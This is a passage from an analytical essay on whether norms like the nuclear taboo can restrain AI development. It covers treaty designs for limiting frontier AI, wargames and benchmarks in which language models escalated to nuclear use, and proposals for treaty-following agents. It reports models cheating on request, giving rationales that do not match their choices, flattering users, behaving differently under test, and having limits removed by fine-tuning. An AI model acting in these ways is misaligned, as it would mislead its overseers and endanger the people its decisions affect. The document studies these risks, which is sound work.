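Comparing months with decades is also imprecise. As Dasdan points out, the historical numbers measure how long governments took to agree on treaties after someone had used the weapon. For AI, the relevant interval is between the first credible evidence of a dangerous ability and its deployment, and nobody knows how long that will be.

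A norm can also outlast the technology that prompted it. The duty to assess an experiment before starting it survived long after biologists stopped fearing recombinant DNA. A rule that developers must show that a model is safe before training a larger one would not go out of date with each new release. An early limit that slows development would also give a stronger norm more time to form, even if few people believe in the limit.

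### A ban that does not wait

If the danger is close, governments may have to act before anyone has internalized restraint. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that fear would be enough, because leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill their own children would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. Inspectors would watch for cheating, and treaty members would use military force as a last resort against a country that refused to stop.

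Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to start by building an "off switch", the laws, institutions and chip monitoring they would need to halt frontier AI development. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe by default. Sceptics could support this first stage because it doesn't commit anyone to a halt. Governments would later use the off switch to halt development until researchers had justified confidence that it was safe to resume, which could take decades. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits.

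Enforcement could start such a ban, but it probably could not sustain one for decades on its own. The Versailles clauses failed partly because British officials stopped thinking them worth enforcing. The countries enforcing an AI ban would need to keep believing in a danger that the ban prevented anyone from seeing, even as new governments took office and companies kept describing the medicines and profits the world was missing. For the ban to last, at least the enforcing countries would have to internalize the rule.

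### How a limit ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when governments should relax such a limit. Finke surveys eight agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies a condition under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. Most only say how a member can leave early.

Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed an agreement capping training computation, and uses four criteria to judge possible conditions for raising the cap. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the risk has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell when the world has met it. The other two criteria are how much freedom the condition leaves to governments and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

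| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
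| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members specify the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion. Only progress in safety and preparedness rates high on it, and nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress. Companies would work to satisfy the wording of any condition, regardless of its purpose. Opponents of AI could also cheat, for example by staging incidents to keep a limit in place.

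Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement to give a new organization time to draft conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. The notice period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

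A temporary limit like this would create different habits than a permanent ban. When a country gives up nerve gas for good, its factories close and its officers plan without it. Under a five-year cap, a company would have good reason to keep its team together, improve its methods and collect chips for the day the cap ended. Finke sees this danger in any limit with a fixed end date. Something similar happened under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934, designed the largest battleships ever built while the treaty still bound it, and laid down the first of them in 1937, the year after the treaty expired. Such preparation matters because, as Legro's work on military culture suggests, organizations tend to push against limits on weapons they have planned around.

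Under a temporary limit, people could still internalize the norm that nobody trains a larger model until the agreed evidence exists. But if the limit lapses when members cannot agree, everyone learns to prepare for the restart. If it instead stays in place until members agree to lift it, companies have to make the case for going ahead. That would probably build a stronger norm, but fewer governments would sign up to it.

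### If the limit is a mistake

An internalized limit would also do harm if the danger turned out to be small or easy to fix. AI might have sped up the search for medicines or made poor countries richer, and people would not know what they had missed. The habits that make a norm strong would make the mistake hard to correct. Schneider, who favours taboos, admits that their logic "can be plain wrong" and that people can forget what they are for. A ban on building advanced models might also prevent the experiments that would show them to be safe.

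Supporters of a halt reply that people can lift a mistaken limit but cannot undo extinction. This is a strong argument for accepting some delay, but it does not establish how much, and it depends on the mistaken limit actually being lifted. Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules within a few years, but they had never come to regard the research as shameful, and they could test its risks in the laboratory without causing the harm they feared. A moral stigma on AI would be harder to remove, because evidence that the work is safe does not rebut the charge that it is evil.

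Written conditions for relaxing the limit would help by reminding people why it exists. They would also keep the limit from becoming a taboo in Tannenwald's strict sense, because people would still regularly consider whether to go ahead.

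## Whether norms survive when AI systems take part in decisions

Norms have restrained governments partly because the people who would have to carry out a violation can refuse. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine, and its captain, thinking war might have begun, wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member's later account, a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. If AI systems take over the work of such people, a norm could lose the people who would refuse to break it, without anyone arguing against the norm itself.

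*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) explains why an AI agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law would carry out an illegal order more readily than a human official. It would have no moral objection to the order, little reason to leak it, no career to lose and no prosecution to fear. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

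The number of people an illegal operation needs also matters. Suppose it needs ten officials, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, and the copies all respond alike with the same 10 percent chance of refusing or leaking, the chance that at least one does so falls to 10 percent.

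Some governments may see that as an advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may find a threat more believable if no human can back out of it.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

AI models might have picked up the nuclear taboo, because developers can train them to refuse some requests and they learn from a great deal of human writing about nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

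Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven were non-nuclear forms of pressure or war, and ten involved nuclear weapons. Payne showed the models only verbal descriptions of the steps, not the numbers used for scoring. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

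| Highest step reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. This figure may overstate how often a model attacked, because it includes threats to destroy cities, which rank above a tactical strike on the ladder. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the same percentage for signalling.

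Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule made a lesser choice more extreme. No model chose a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six out of eight. In one of these, it held back for most of the game, then on turn 19 of 20 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

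Payne concludes that "the nuclear taboo is no impediment to nuclear escalation" by these models. The models mostly discussed tactical nuclear weapons as useful tools and treated all-out war as the outcome to avoid. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned its restraint through training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If so, the training raised the threshold for using nuclear weapons without ruling it out. Payne also suggests models may lack the fear that helps people hold back, or that the human taboo might break under similar pressure.

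### Playing a leader and advising one

The rules of the game favoured escalation, so a model that took winning to be its task had a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons. Each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between them, and a side with enough territory won. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. In the instructions for one scenario, Payne acknowledged that the taboo "exists for good reason" but told the players that, facing national annihilation, "all options must be considered".

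Payne also had no human players, so the results cannot show that people would have held back under the same rules. Players in the Cold War games that Reid Pauly studied were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but they played different games. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation.

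Payne told Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but that AI already advises human strategists. Asking models for advice would therefore be a test closer to how they are used. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios, with each model recommending one of five courses of action. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

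*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found nearly the opposite with a board game. Nine models each chose the final move for a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians and said the country's leaders expected to win. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

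All three researchers or teams tested GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared.

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis game, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis game, deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice in a crisis | Use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last move of a board game, in English | Launch in 100% of runs, even when already winning |

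A model has many more chances to choose nuclear escalation in a whole game than in a single answer, and Payne's figures include the gravest threats. Even so, the results differ too much for the model to have a fixed attitude to nuclear weapons. The objection that a model's play does not predict its advice is therefore right. But a cautious answer to a multiple-choice question also does not predict what the model would advise after days of crisis, with a deadline approaching and a leader who wants to win.

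Newer models have replaced the three Payne tested, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the same game with them. The nearest evidence, which concerns different choices, comes from *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the instructions emphasized coercion, while reminders of law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

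Language can have a similar effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the instructions were in English, it launched far less often if told to reason in Japanese than if told to reason in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims, although no model mentioned Hiroshima. But five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, and Sonnet launched in 90 percent of runs even in Japanese when it was losing. Some models have evidently absorbed part of the human norm, but their restraint depends on the wording of the task and gives way under pressure.

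Models may also apply a norm unequally. In an informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to save 1,000 of its own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. The model chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 when they were Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. If the result holds up, it resembles the way Europeans once condemned poison gas mainly when the victims counted as "civilized".

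Human leaders would still make the final decision, but advisers influence what they consider. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. An AI adviser that regularly lists a nuclear threat among the options also makes the threat seem more normal.

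### An agent that refuses to break a treaty

If reminders of law can restrain a model, a developer could try to build legal restraint into it. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that states deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. The states would negotiate the treaty themselves, and each would know that the others' agents were bound by the same text. In principle, this would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which have hindered many arms control agreements.

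Suppose a treaty forbids members' AI agents from attacking other members' power grids, and an intelligence agency asks its AI agent to prepare for such an attack. In the simplest version of the proposal, the agent would write out its reasoning before acting.

1. It looks for anything in the goal, or in its own plan, that the treaty might forbid.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers the plausible interpretations. Here it would have to decide whether preparing an attack counts as attacking.
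3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty has set up.
4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty accepts.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative. Otherwise it goes ahead.

The agent therefore interprets the treaty first. It could use the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the treaty's members could write special rules and appoint arbitrators to settle disputes. The choice matters because governments have often escaped a rule by reinterpreting it. Japan's Cabinet Legislation Bureau interpreted Article 9 of the constitution to allow an army, and American government lawyers narrowed the definition of torture. A government that trained its own agent could train it to use the interpretation the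 government wanted. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents will probably help write and enforce the law as well as obey it, so they may influence the rules that bind them.

In March 2026, Osmond and Jego objected in *Mind the Gap* that such an agent polices itself by generating text, which they call "merely advanced prompt engineering". A model predicts likely words, so it will sometimes approve an action it should refuse. They argue that real control comes from limiting which systems the agent can reach and running it in an isolated environment.

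The inconsistency of AI models is a strong objection to relying on an agent's reasoning alone. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models were asked each question five times, and in 24 percent of cases they gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If an agent refuses an unlawful order 90 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, an official who asks seven times has a 52 percent chance of getting it to agree at least once. A human who has refused once will probably refuse again, and may report the request.

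Access controls cannot replace legal judgement either. They can keep an agent out of a foreign power grid, but they cannot distinguish a chemical order for a dye from one for a weapon. A state would need both, and a record of every refusal for the other members to inspect.

Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves describe a deeper problem. The reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. In experiments they cite, models correctly explained how lawyers identify customary international law, then failed to use that method. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might find a legal excuse for whatever its government prefers.

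### Limits that training can add and remove

Training an AI model could establish a rule much faster than staff turnover does. In the earlier example, it took four years of turnover before half the agency accepted the rule. A developer can train a limit into a model in months, and every copy of that model then has it.

Whoever controls the training can remove the limit just as quickly. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) or give it hidden instructions. Slow turnover among people delays new norms but also protects old ones, a protection AI models lack. Treaty members could publish their agents' instructions, but they would still have to prove that the agents in use were running on those instructions.

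A state that installs AI agents that follow a treaty has built a commitment into its institutions, as the United States did when it wrote the destruction of its chemical weapons into law, but its leaders may not have accepted the rule. It is also hard to tell whether a model has a stable disposition to follow the rule. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, much as a government may comply only while inspectors are in the country.

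Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets limits for the company's own models. It puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

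These limits mainly protect people from a model that acts against their wishes. Treaty-following is meant for cases where the people in charge want the wrong thing. The two are compatible if the model may refuse an order but does not resist being switched off, like a conscientious objector who accepts dismissal. But the government could then replace it with a model that would comply, much as President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

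A treaty could make such a switch harder to hide by requiring members to give notice before retraining or replacing their agents. The people doing the retraining could also refuse or report it. But two engineers might be able to do what once took ten officials. If each person independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing or leaking, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from about 65 percent with ten people to 19 percent with two.
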